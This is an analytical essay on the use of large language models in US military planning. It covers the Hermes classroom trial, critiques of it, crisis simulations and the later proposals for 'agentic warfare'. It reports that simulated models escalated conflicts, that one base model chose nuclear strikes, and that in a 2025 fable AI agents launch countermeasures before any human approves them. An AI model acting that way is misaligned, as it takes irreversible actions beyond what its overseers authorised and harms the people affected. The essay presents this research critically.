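# Benjamin Jensen and Dan Tadross on large language models in military planning

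## The 2023 article and the experiment behind it

In *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, Benjamin Jensen and Dan Tadross described a classroom experiment at a US Marine Corps school and argued from it that military planners should start using AI systems like those behind ChatGPT. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and strategy, published the article on 12 April 2023. Jensen was then an Army reserve officer, a professor of strategic studies at Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting, and a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He still teaches at the school, and CSIS now lists him as director of its Futures Lab, which builds AI into war games. Tadross, a Marine reservist, managed the defence and intelligence accounts at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers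 and works for the Defense Department.

A military planning team, made up of staff officers, starts with mission analysis, in which it works out the task, the situation and the limits. The team then develops several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission. It tests them in a war game against a simulated enemy, compares them and recommends one to the commander, who decides. These stages make up most of the seven steps in the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of American doctrine for joint planning. The U.S. Marine Corps has its own six-step version, and an earlier edition of its *Marine Corps Planning Process* renamed mission analysis "problem framing".

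A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and drafts text by predicting what comes next. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in September 2023 that the models learn "to fill in the blanks" (*Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A likely continuation can be false, and a false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

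### The Hermes trial

Jensen and Tadross open the article with a fable set in "20XX". Colonel Luddite wants to trap the enemy in a double envelopment, as Hannibal did at Cannae, and has drawn the manoeuvre on a whiteboard. Major Turing has put the idea to a language model that draws on intelligence reports, imagery and projections of fuel consumption. She thinks the colonel is working from incomplete information and untested assumptions. She offers to check an alternative with officers and sergeants who know the area, but the colonel wants his drawing put on a PowerPoint slide.

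The fable is much more ambitious than the experiment. In the fable, Turing's model takes imagery and fuel into account. Hermes, the experimental model available to Jensen and Tadross, worked with text, and they concede that language models tend to handle distances and counting poorly, which make up most of a fuel estimate.

A 2022 command brief from the School of Advanced Warfighting describes a 48-week course with seven planning exercises, more than ten war games and some 24,000 pages of reading, after which Marine students receive the Corps's operational planner specialty. The officers questioning Hermes were therefore training to lead planning teams and had the background to notice at least some bad answers.

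A team of volunteers from Scale AI began by adapting one of the school's existing exercises. The students had to design what the American military calls "operations, activities, and investments" across a whole theatre to deter an adversary without fighting. This kind of problem suits a language model better than a battle does, because much of it concerns politics, trade and how governments behave, all subjects with a lot of published text. Relatively little of it depends on calculating how fast a military column can move.

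Next the volunteers loaded the texts, which included doctrinal publications, open-source intelligence (lawfully available material such as news reports and public records), academic literature on deterrence, and the adversary's own doctrine. Jensen and Tadross do not say which underlying model they used or what "loading" involved. Engineers can train a model further on a set of documents, or they can have it search the documents each time someone asks a question. A planner would want to know which method was used, because a system that searches the documents can show the passage behind an answer, which an officer can then read.

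Before the exercise, the Scale AI team trained the students in how the model processed its reference texts and how to ask it a question or a series of questions. Once the exercise began, the designers logged the students' questions and talked with them informally about their progress. They used what they learned to refine Hermes as the exercise went on and to help the students recognize when it was hallucinating.

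Many of the students' questions were about economics. They asked how economic statecraft shaped lines of communication, the routes along which forces and supplies move, and what that meant for strategy in the theatre. Some questions covered the economic links of a whole region, and others covered details of single countries, such as election dates or large infrastructure projects in China's Belt and Road Initiative. The students were looking for what Jensen and Tadross call "seams", weak points in the situation that a well-placed activity could exploit. They also asked Hermes for hypotheses about where and when their side might hold an advantage.

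Other questions concerned the opponent. Jensen and Tadross give two examples: "What is a joint blockade?" and a question about how an unnamed country uses its diesel submarines. They write that Hermes "proved outstanding" on doctrine.

Hermes supplied information and suggested ideas while the students developed courses of action. Jensen and Tadross write that it helped planners "refine their courses of action", meaning options the students had devised, and that its answers on doctrine helped them develop the adversary's courses of action. They do not describe Hermes producing a finished plan, or even a complete option for a team to edit.

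That is still a substantial role. Most of the questions belong to the early part of planning, and the U.S. Marine Corps' current manual, *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026), treats problem framing as the most important step because no amount of later planning can make up for misunderstanding the problem. The adversary's courses of action also matter because a planning team tests its own options against the enemy it has imagined. If a model gives a wrong but believable answer about how that enemy uses its submarines, the error can make a weak plan look sound in the war game.

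### Three insights, and the cautions that go with them

Jensen and Tadross drew three "critical insights" from the trial. The first, which came out of the design work, was that "you cannot rely on others to understand your profession." They argue that officers cannot simply buy expertise from outside, but have to spend time explaining to programmers what planners do and which problems are hard. Students and faculty at the school worked closely with the Scale AI team, and Jensen and Tadross credit this collaboration with making Hermes useful to the exercise rather than a distraction. They add that the model "accelerated the planning process", but give no timings.

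This is probably the least contentious of the three, and it would hold for most software. But it requires more work from the armed forces than it may seem to. An officer who spends a month helping engineers choose reference texts is away from other duties, and somebody has to repeat the work when doctrine changes.

The second insight is that "falsification is still a human responsibility". Jensen and Tadross want planners to treat a model's answers as claims and look for evidence that would prove them wrong. In its manual, the Marine Corps similarly describes plans as hypotheses that execution will test. Jensen and Tadross warn that a team without training risks confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever supports one's existing view.

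Jensen explained the connection more fully that September, when he testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He said he had watched officers "tinker" with language models in the classroom, and that the way to teach them was to "make them think like Socrates". Otherwise, he said, they would get confirmation bias, because a model is basically predicting how users will finish their own sentence. If he is right, a colonel who asks why his envelopment will succeed has already made a biased answer more likely. In his written testimony, *Addressing the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jensen (2023) also described the opposite error. He wrote that people who treat technology as magic take a model's outputs as "either sacred or evil", and that an analyst with no grounding in statistics may disagree with a model and be unable to explain why.

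The article illustrates hallucination with examples from other sources. In one, journalists asked a language model to write a quarterly report for Tesla. The report read well, but the model had filled in the profit with a random number that was wildly wrong. The example is well chosen for soldiers because staff papers are full of figures, and hurried readers tend to assume that somebody has checked them if the prose is fluent.

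The second example concerns bias. Users asked a model to write a short computer program to judge whether someone was a good scientist, and the program returned yes if the person was white and male. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article on the weaknesses of ChatGPT, lists the same kind of request among that system's failures. So this example came from a commercial chatbot, and the Tesla report came from journalists' experiments. Jensen and Tadross had a log of student questions and watched for hallucinations during the exercise, yet they do not report any mistakes that Hermes made. Planners would have learned more from one real error, with a note on whether the students caught it, than from either anecdote.

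Jensen and Tadross also write that machines hallucinate "(also called stochastic parroting)", which conflates two ideas. A hallucination is a false statement in a particular answer. "Stochastic parrot" is a phrase that critics of language models coined in 2021 to describe how they thought the models always work, stringing words together by probability without understanding them. Such a model may still define a blockade perfectly, because the definition appeared many times in its training text. Planners need different precautions for the two problems. Checking facts will catch a false profit figure, but it will not reveal whether a correct-sounding argument about deterrence has any reasoning behind it.

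Jensen and Tadross's last caution, about distances and counting, gets half a sentence and deserved more. Military plans depend on how far, how many and how long. A team may come to trust a tool because it handles doctrine well, and then have its plan fail because the tool gets the arithmetic wrong.

As a remedy, Jensen and Tadross propose teaching officers critical thinking and basic research methods, and how to turn both into structured questions. They hope officers will in time acquire a new kind of *coup d'œil*, the old term for a commander's ability to take in a situation at a glance. In this case it would be a sense of when to trust a model and when to doubt it. This fits a little awkwardly with the call for falsification. People use intuition when they are not checking, and officers can build a reliable one only with regular feedback on when the model was wrong, which the log at the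 school could have provided.

The third insight, and the largest claim, is that language models, used correctly, can extend "operational art", the thinking by which commanders and staffs connect military actions to strategic aims, weighing means and risks. The back-and-forth between students and the models persuaded Jensen and Tadross of this. By asking, reading the answer and asking again, students came to understand their situation better in terms of time, space and forces.

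Jensen and Tadross quote the official definition of operational art with an ellipsis. In the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, the missing words describe commanders and staffs as "supported by their skill, knowledge, experience, creativity, and judgment". Jensen and Tadross presumably cut these words for length, and the cut does not misrepresent their view, since they insist that the model "augments — but does not replace — the warrior". But the missing words bear directly on that claim. Hermes could add to a student's knowledge and perhaps prompt some creativity. It is harder to tell whether talking to it improves an officer's judgement or gradually replaces it, and a single exercise could not answer that question.

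### What the authors wanted next

Jensen and Tadross make three proposals for later versions of Hermes, the first of which is to give the model a "historical mind" by adding official and academic case studies. A planner worried about a blockade could then ask how past blockades had failed and build new concepts from several of them. Jensen and Tadross expect this to protect officers from bad analogies. It might, because a team that looks at ten blockades is less likely to fixate on the best-known one. But it might equally supply bad analogies faster, and a language model can invent details of a siege just as it can invent a company's profit.

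Next, they want the model to handle maps and military symbols, because the profession "speaks in hieroglyphics as much as words". In their example, a planner facing a distant blockade draws the symbol for "disrupt" on a map, and the model responds with questions about the further tasks that disruption would involve. Such questioning is closer to the Socratic exchange Jensen later recommended to the senators than most of what the students did with Hermes.

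Finally, they call for a "high-side twin", a copy of the system on classified networks that would hold the full inventory of American war plans. They say staffs write most of these plans in isolation and often compare them only when a crisis comes. Two plans may require the same ships. A model with access to all the plans could help planners find such conflicts and estimate how risk in one plan affects the others. They suggest Bayesian methods, which revise a probability as new evidence arrives.

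This proposal offers the most of the three, but the trial supports it least. Hermes contained public texts about a peacetime competition, which faculty or students could consult to check a doubtful answer. Few officers have clearance to read every war plan, so the twin's users would often be unable to check its answers against the originals, even though the second insight had assigned checking to humans.

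### How much weight the trial can bear

Jensen and Tadross accurately describe their work as a pilot effort, "only illustrative of the art of the possible". They overstate its results in the preceding sentence, where they write that it "demonstrated that there is a need" for planners to begin working with language models.

Jensen and Tadross do not report how many students took part. The school reported 19 Marines and a handful of officers from elsewhere for the academic year ending in mid-2023, so if the trial fell in that year, as its timing suggests, the whole pool was around two dozen people. No team worked without Hermes for comparison. Jensen and Tadross report no grades for the resulting plans, and no count of right and wrong answers to support the judgement that the model "proved outstanding" on doctrine. The missing count is the most frustrating omission, because the designers had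 kept track of the questions, and two instructors could have checked a sample of the answers against the doctrine manuals in an afternoon.

Other features of the trial would also tend to make the tool look better. Its makers trained the users, stayed with them through the exercise and adjusted the model as they went. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it means we can learn little from the students' experience about how a staff would fare with the same program and only a short guide. A log of questions shows that officers found the tool worth consulting, but not that it improved their planning.

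The experiment still supports the modest but useful finding that trained planners, given a language model stocked with relevant texts, chose to use it for background research, suggestions and learning about the enemy. This was new information in April 2023, as Jensen and Tadross knew of no earlier use of a language model to support military planning.

Tadross worked for Scale AI, the company that built Hermes, and the article discloses this in both the text and the author note. Readers did not yet know about Donovan, the company's commercial language-model platform for defence and intelligence users, which Scale AI announced on 10 May 2023, four weeks after the article appeared. The announcement, which Intelligence Community News carried in *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*, named the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps as the customer.

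Scale AI's advertising claimed more than the article did. *Donovan* (2023), the company's page for an online demonstration that June, promised that the platform would help users "understand, plan, and act in minutes instead of weeks" and would generate courses of action, which Jensen and Tadross had not claimed for Hermes. The same page introduced Tadross as a 12-year Marine veteran and a founding member of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center who had "been supporting the development of Donovan". By December the company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was lobbying for quicker adoption. In his *Written Statement for the National Security AI Insight Forum* (2023), he told senators that the Defense Department had to move past a "pilot program mentality" and asked for $200 million to put AI into use within each of the military services.

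The account of the trial may still be true, but one of the two people describing the experiment had a commercial reason to want it to go well, and the article contains no measurement that an outsider could use to correct for that.

Public evidence does not establish that Hermes became Donovan. The closest link is to a later product, Defense Llama, a model that runs inside Donovan. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Tadross traced Defense Llama "in some ways" to experiments with military partners, including the School of Advanced Warfighting. He also said that commercial models, built to be safe for the general public, sometimes refused to answer officers' questions about warfare, a problem the 2023 article does not mention. An officer who was advised to seek a diplomatic solution in the middle of an exercise would,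 he said, "slam the laptop closed".

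## Objections and Jensen's reply, 2023 to 2024

Few people who argued about language models and war over the next two years mentioned Jensen and Tadross's article. Two researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology were an exception. In *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, Caballero and Jenkins (2024) cite the article as their source for Hermes, which they list among dozens of military and intelligence projects. They add that Hermes and some wargaming experiments at Marine Corps University "demonstrated that LLMs can enhance the planning process", although the Hermes pilot had no comparison group and no scores.

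Caballero and Jenkins are more cautious than that sentence suggests. They expect the largest gains from dull work, such as summarising reports as they move up a bureaucracy, and they call the use of language models for real strategic planning "more fraught". They are more hopeful about training planners, because a student can replay the same war game and correct earlier mistakes. Hermes falls somewhere between training and real planning, since students used it in a classroom but on a problem of theatre strategy.

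In *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2024, Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University write that the Marine Corps and the Air Force are trying language models for war games, planning and basic administration. That sentence names neither Hermes nor its makers, and it would fit other experiments at Marine Corps University equally well. The essay opposes the general idea and does not name Jensen and Tadross's article, so it is not a direct answer to them.

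At the end of their article, Jensen and Tadross compared people who ignore language models to the "confident men on horseback" who dismissed tanks and bombers before the Second World War. But enthusiasts oversold both weapons, according to *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, published by the US Army War College. Basil Liddell Hart and J. F. C. Fuller thought the tank would make infantry largely obsolete, but an army that disbanded its infantry on Fuller's advice would have been worse off than one that dismissed tanks. Giulio Douhet argued that bombers could force a surrender without costly ground battles.

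### Can a machine reason like a commander?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), two scholars of international relations at the University of Leicester, made the most ambitious objection. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, they argue that people who expect AI to make command decisions, or even to assist with them, misunderstand both AI and war. They address the same idea as Jensen and Tadross, but their criticism covers machine learning as a whole. They submitted the paper to the Journal of Strategic Studies in November 2022, five months before Jensen and Tadross published their article, and the final version does not cite it.

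Their argument runs as follows:

1. Command decisions need abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation in a new situation.
2. Machine learning is inductive: it draws predictions from past observations.
3. Neither kind of reasoning can stand in for the other, and more data or computing power will not change this.
4. AI can therefore be of only limited use in command, whether tactical or strategic.

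If this is right, it affects only some of what the students did with Hermes. Looking up what a joint blockade is doesn't require abduction. But students also asked Hermes for hypotheses about where and when their side might hold an advantage, and abduction is proposing a hypothesis to fit a confusing situation. Jensen and Tadross had raised the subject of logic themselves, asking whether the profession could adopt habits of mind "more inductive than deductive", but they did not discuss abduction.

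Medical diagnosis is a standard example of abduction. A physician starts with a fever, a rash and an odd blood result, and works back to the disease that would best explain them. In October 2026 Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, a study comparing its diagnostic system with physicians. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%.

This is very hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine-learning system cannot reason abductively. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the system merely matches patients to patterns in earlier cases, but experienced physicians do much of that too, as do generals who have read a lot of military history.

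They could also use a stricter definition of abduction. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the Army War College, who apply the argument to generative AI in Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, quote a description of abduction as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". Diagnosis would not count under this definition, because the disease can be known. Most of a planning team's work would not count either, because it concerns things that can be known, such as the depth of a harbour, the enemy's published doctrine and sometimes the number of submarines in port. The argument would then apply only to the commander's final decision, which Jensen and Tadross never proposed to hand over.

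In their endnotes, Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest obstacle they identify. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can solve every instance of it, and they cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering contains such problems. If no program can solve every problem in a card game, the same is presumably true of war. But undecidability also limits human commanders, and a commander only needs a better solution than the enemy's, not a perfect one.

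The first of the better reasons to doubt that success in medicine will carry over to war is that an enemy, unlike a disease, will study its opponent's methods and try to mislead. When Hunter and Bowen discussed their paper on the podcast Angry Planet, one of the topics was "The enemy gets a vote". They give an example from air combat in their notes. In 2020 an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, but the scholars Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay doubted how much this proved, because a simpler threat had fooled the program after it had adapted to complex ones. Caballero and Jenkins describe how an enemy could exploit the same weakness deliberately, by manipulating the model that informs a commander and so laying a trap in advance.

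Military planning also lacks known correct answers against which to test a model. Microsoft could score its system because each case had a known diagnosis, and developers can use such scores to improve a system. Caballero and Jenkins write that for national security planning "no textbook contains the right answers", and that even the writings of Sun Tzu and Clausewitz probably do not contain a recipe for carrying out a strategy. A plan's success or failure can also depend on luck or enemy mistakes rather than its quality. This makes it harder to train a model for strategy and to tell whether the training worked. *From Reliability to Fit*, a 2026 article from the Army War College, draws a similar contrast between software that identifies enemy vehicles, which people can check and retrain, and language models used for planning.

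The medical results contradict Hunter and Bowen's claim about logic. Nobody has produced a comparable test for strategy, so their doubts about war itself have not been refuted.

### Two experiments with simulated crises

Other critics used simulations to test how language models would run countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional nations with their own histories and goals, some of which conflicted. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations. The team tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

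Each simulation lasted 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. On every turn a nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with no crisis, an invasion or a cyberattack.

The researchers scored each action for severity on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and non-nuclear violence at 28. All the models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks in any scenario. GPT-3.5 escalated the most of the four ordinary models. Its average score in the scenario without a crisis rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that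 would predict these jumps.

Nuclear attacks were rare. In the scenario without a crisis, they made up about 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. GPT-4-Base chose them about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." This result is the least useful because no sensible army would deploy a base model. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. No people played the same game, so the scores do not show whether human governments would have done better.

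Lamparth and Schneider, who had both worked on that experiment, helped run another with human players. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they recommended a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of players in the same game.

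Across the two moves there were 21 possible actions. For 16 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The simulated teams were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon for targeting.

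Some of the smaller findings matter more for planners. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and Lamparth and colleagues describe their discussions as a "farcical harmony". A team's choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or every player as an aggressive sociopath. A staff that used these models to imagine how different opponents would react could have received the same reactions for each one.

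Developers have since replaced all of these models several times over, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The models in the experiments also had a different role from Hermes: they made decisions or played advisers, whereas Hermes answered questions from students who then wrote their own plans.

### From advice to obedience

Rivera and colleagues foresaw this objection. They distinguish between a model that advises a human decision-maker and one with authority to act, and they agree that the first is more likely and seems safer. But they warn that decisions in a conflict involve more information than anyone can absorb, so people may come to rely on the model's advice and carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation". The model would then make the decisions in practice, even without formal authority.

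This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Rivera and colleagues took the idea from research in other fields and did not test it, though later trials with officers have. The worry was still current in 2026, when Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* described damage to human judgement as a greater danger than autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's rush to adopt language models.

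The connection is only partly convincing for a tool like Hermes. A definition of a blockade contains no advice to follow. But a student who asks where an advantage might lie, or how the enemy would respond, gets something close to advice, and a model that tends toward escalation could skew the answer without recommending anything. The risk grows as planners move from looking things up to asking what they should do.

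Three Army researchers, Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin (2024), explain in *AI's Not to Reason Why (Because We Don't Know If It Can)* why asking a model to justify its advice may not help an officer who suspects the advice is bad. They describe a workshop on AI-generated courses of action, where an officer worried about recommending one to his commander without being able to say why. A model will give a reason if asked, but they warn that the reason "could be another hallucination", generated because it suits the question and not because it describes how the model reached its answer.

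Hawkins and colleagues do not respond directly to Jensen and Tadross, but their article exposes a gap in the pair's advice to planners, which was to question the model in an "ongoing dialogue" and try to falsify its claims. If the model's explanations are unreliable, questioning it further does not test those claims. The officer has to check the facts elsewhere and build an argument for the course of action that would stand up without the model. This is good staff practice anyway, but it takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

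### The reply of September 2024

Jensen answered the critics as a group, this time writing with Yasir Atalan and Ian Reynolds, researchers at the CSIS Futures Lab, instead of Tadross. Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024) wrote in *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them*, published in War on the Rocks, that both prophets and alarmists were exaggerating. The title adapts the political scientist Alexander Wendt's argument that "anarchy is what states make of it", meaning that rivalry between states comes from how they behave towards one another and is not a fixed law.

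Jensen and his co-authors argue that a model's outputs reflect its training data and instructions. They say the results of a recent crisis simulation with language-model agents, almost certainly the one by Rivera and colleagues, should not be "overly worrisome". They write that a model that escalates was trained on data more escalatory than its developers wanted, and that a model instructed to de-escalate will look for ways to do so.

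They also cite a CSIS war game in which national security experts knew varying amounts about a nuclear rival's AI. How much the players knew had no statistically significant effect on how they judged the risk of escalation. This finding does not answer Rivera and colleagues, because it concerns people's beliefs about an enemy's AI, while their worry was about the advice a model gives its own side.

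Jensen and colleagues' concessions are more important than their rebuttal. They write that nobody can yet rely on language models to act alone, and that the models "lack strategic reasoning". They want armed forces to use the models only for narrow, clearly defined jobs, such as summarising large amounts of information and recreating historical cases in war games, and only after considerable experiment and with human oversight.

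In 2023 Jensen had described language models as a possible extension of operational art. The two positions are compatible if the officer does all the strategic reasoning and the model only fetches and arranges material. That is a smaller claim than "revolutionize" in the first article's title suggested, and it puts Jensen close to Caballero and Jenkins. Jensen and his co-authors do not address Hunter and Bowen's argument about abduction, though they agreed that the models of the day could not reason strategically.

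By then Jensen's institution, CSIS, also had a formal partnership with Scale AI. Semafor's *Scale AI partners with think tank CSIS* (2023) reported that the two organisations announced it on 15 November 2023. According to CSIS, the partners planned to use Donovan to build customised language models for research on strategy, starting with war games, decision support and a "Turing Test" for international relations strategy. The note at the end of the reply discloses that Atalan and Reynolds led a project on Donovan. They recommended that users customise and test models for each job, a service that Scale AI sold. This commercial link does not make the advice wrong, and many people without one would give the same advice.

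### Can users turn escalation down?

The claim that users can adjust a model's aggression is testable, and the evidence before the reply was mixed. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without the president's priorities, which included avoiding an escalating crisis and protecting American lives. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the priorities were included, possibly because protecting American lives had more influence on its choices than avoiding escalation.

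*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) provided better support. Elbaum and Panter rebuilt Rivera and colleagues' scenario without an initial crisis and had a small model from the French company Mistral play the eight nations. They first lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Then they restored the original temperature and added short instructions to the prompt.

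| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The models rarely chose nuclear attacks, and never did when instructed to consider de-escalation. Adding that instruction requires no technical skill, so the result is good evidence for Jensen's side. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

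Results from one small model are not enough to support that claim. They chose the model as a hard test because they expected one with little safety training to escalate more quickly than the earlier ones. Yet its starting score of 6.37 was well below the averages that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4 (9.78) and GPT-3.5 (20.87) in the same scenario, so the test may have been easier than intended. The study also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a country that gave up everything it was asked for would have scored very well.

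Jensen's next study made the risks look larger. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios. The team included all three people who wrote the reply and four people from Scale AI. Each scenario described a foreign-policy problem and offered two or three responses, and the researchers varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. They measured the models' preferences rather than marking answers right or wrong, because they believe that international politics seldom has an objectively correct answer.

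The models differed most over the use of force. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B were the most escalatory, and GPT-4o was the least. When the only choices were to use force or not, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. An American planner could therefore have received more warlike advice than a Chinese planner who put the same problem to the same model.

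These results support the reply's claim that models differ, but they complicate its explanation. The smaller version of Llama 3.1 chose force at a rate 26% higher than the larger version, although Meta trained the two on much the same text, so training data cannot fully explain the difference. A buyer could not have predicted the gap from a description of the data, and someone had to test the models to find it.

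In the benchmark paper, Jensen and colleagues repeat the slogan from their reply, but they also write that using off-the-shelf models in high-stakes national security work is "high risk" without robust efforts to correct the models' biases. Their example is NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot that lets service members experiment with language models. Without measures designed for particular tasks, they say, nobody can reliably anticipate how such models will behave in defence scenarios.

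## The authors' later case for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Jensen and his co-authors wanted armed forces to limit language models to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. By then, two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory had tried using a model for the far bigger job of writing courses of action. Neither Jensen nor Tadross took part, but their proposals soon moved in the same direction.

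### From answers to plans

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planning assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Its standing instructions include excerpts from doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence. For each mission the user adds the objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position. In the test, the force had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side.

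The model returns a course of action within seconds, with a name, a short summary of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit. Each order is either to move to a point on the map, fighting any enemy met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The software draws the orders as arrows on a map, and an officer revises the plan by typing a comment. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments every time. One was an instruction for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The other was to send the scouts alone to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, which would head for the enemy's artillery. These comments determine much of the plan, so the scores after feedback partly reflect the planning of the person who wrote the comments.

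The plans then ran in StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game that Army researchers had modified so its units represented tanks, infantry and aircraft. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit lost or pulled back across a bridge. Even without comments, the text-only version on average beat earlier AI systems, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert, who steered the units throughout with a mouse and keyboard.

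That is a strong result for a model that gave each unit a single order and could not intervene afterwards. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other systems, and the human lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suspect the single order caused the losses. The scoring penalized these losses lightly, since destroying one enemy unit offset losing one friendly unit, and the rules listed in the paper gave no points for taking the objective.

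The enemy in the game also did not adapt. Its ground units went to fixed positions at the crossings, its aircraft flew the same patrol every time, and the model knew where all of them were. No order dealt with fuel or ammunition, and the mission involved no allies, civilians or political limits. A theatre staff spends much of its time on these things. COA-GPT could turn a description of a small battle into workable orders, but planning a campaign requires much more.

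### The sequel

In April 2025 Jensen and Tadross wrote again for War on the Rocks, this time with Matthew Strohmeyer, a retired Air Force officer who led the development of "agentic warfare" at Scale AI. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that AI agents will take over much of the work of military staffs. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with limited human direction. Hermes responded when a student asked a question, whereas an agent could monitor shipping data overnight and run a simulation when the data changed.

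The sequel also opens with a story. At 02:35 on 22 March 2026, a logistics agent finds that the prices of iron, copper and coal resemble those before Japan's surprise attack on Port Arthur in 1904. An intelligence agent rates the evidence inconclusive. A planning agent runs more scenarios anyway, and a few minutes later it urges the human planners to update their crisis plans while prompting other AI systems to begin "national-level countermeasures".

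In the 2023 fable, Major Turing offered to check her alternative with officers and sergeants who knew the area, but nobody checks anything in the new story. The system looks for more data "to reinforce its predictions", which automates the confirmation bias that Jensen and Tadross had warned about. Anyone who searches decades of commodity prices will find some months that resemble early 1904, most of which will not have led to a war. The agents also start countermeasures before anyone approves them, although the authors write elsewhere in the article that agents would act with human oversight.

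| | 2023 article | 2025 sequel |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine does | Answers questions, suggests ideas, explains the enemy's doctrine | Watches incoming data, drafts options, war-games them with other agents, recommends changes to war plans |
| What people do | Ask questions, write the courses of action, try to falsify the answers | Oversee the agents and decide among the options that reach them |
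| How urgent adoption is | Planners need to begin working with the models | America must move first or fall behind for good |

The change in the human role matters most. In the sequel, agents debate options, reject some and forward the rest, so planners might never see what the agents had discarded. If the agents shared a blind spot, planners would not be able to tell from the shortlist. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, which is a reason to take this risk seriously, even though they ran on older models.

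The three authors recommend that the armed forces use agents in exercises, buy more computing power, organize their data and redesign staffs so that people and agents work together. They caution that agents are only as good as their information and that theory needs testing in realistic conditions. They do not mention hallucination, which the 2023 article discussed at length.

They justify the hurry by claiming that the first country to adopt agents will gain an advantage that is "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare", and that a latecomer could never catch up. They offer no evidence for either claim. The weaker claim that a staff without agents will be at a disadvantage is reasonable if agents do cut planning from weeks to hours, and officers need time to learn to use them. Those are good reasons to start exercises early, but they do not show that the tools are ready for a war.

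Two of the article's three authors were Scale AI executives. The article says that they had a "commercial as well as patriotic interest" and that Jensen was "just sick of losing wars".

### Replacing Napoleon's staff

Three months later, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) described how a staff might be redesigned in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS report that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded. They argue that a modern headquarters still divides its work much as Napoleon's did, among separate sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on. The sections wait for one another, the staff grows with the amount of data, and a large headquarters is an obvious target for Chinese missiles and hackers.

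They propose three smaller alternatives. The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but reduces each to a few people working through its own AI agent. In the Relational Staff, several teams of agents each write a complete plan, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, chooses among them. In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of officers works with a planning agent while other agents keep adjusting the plans as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change.

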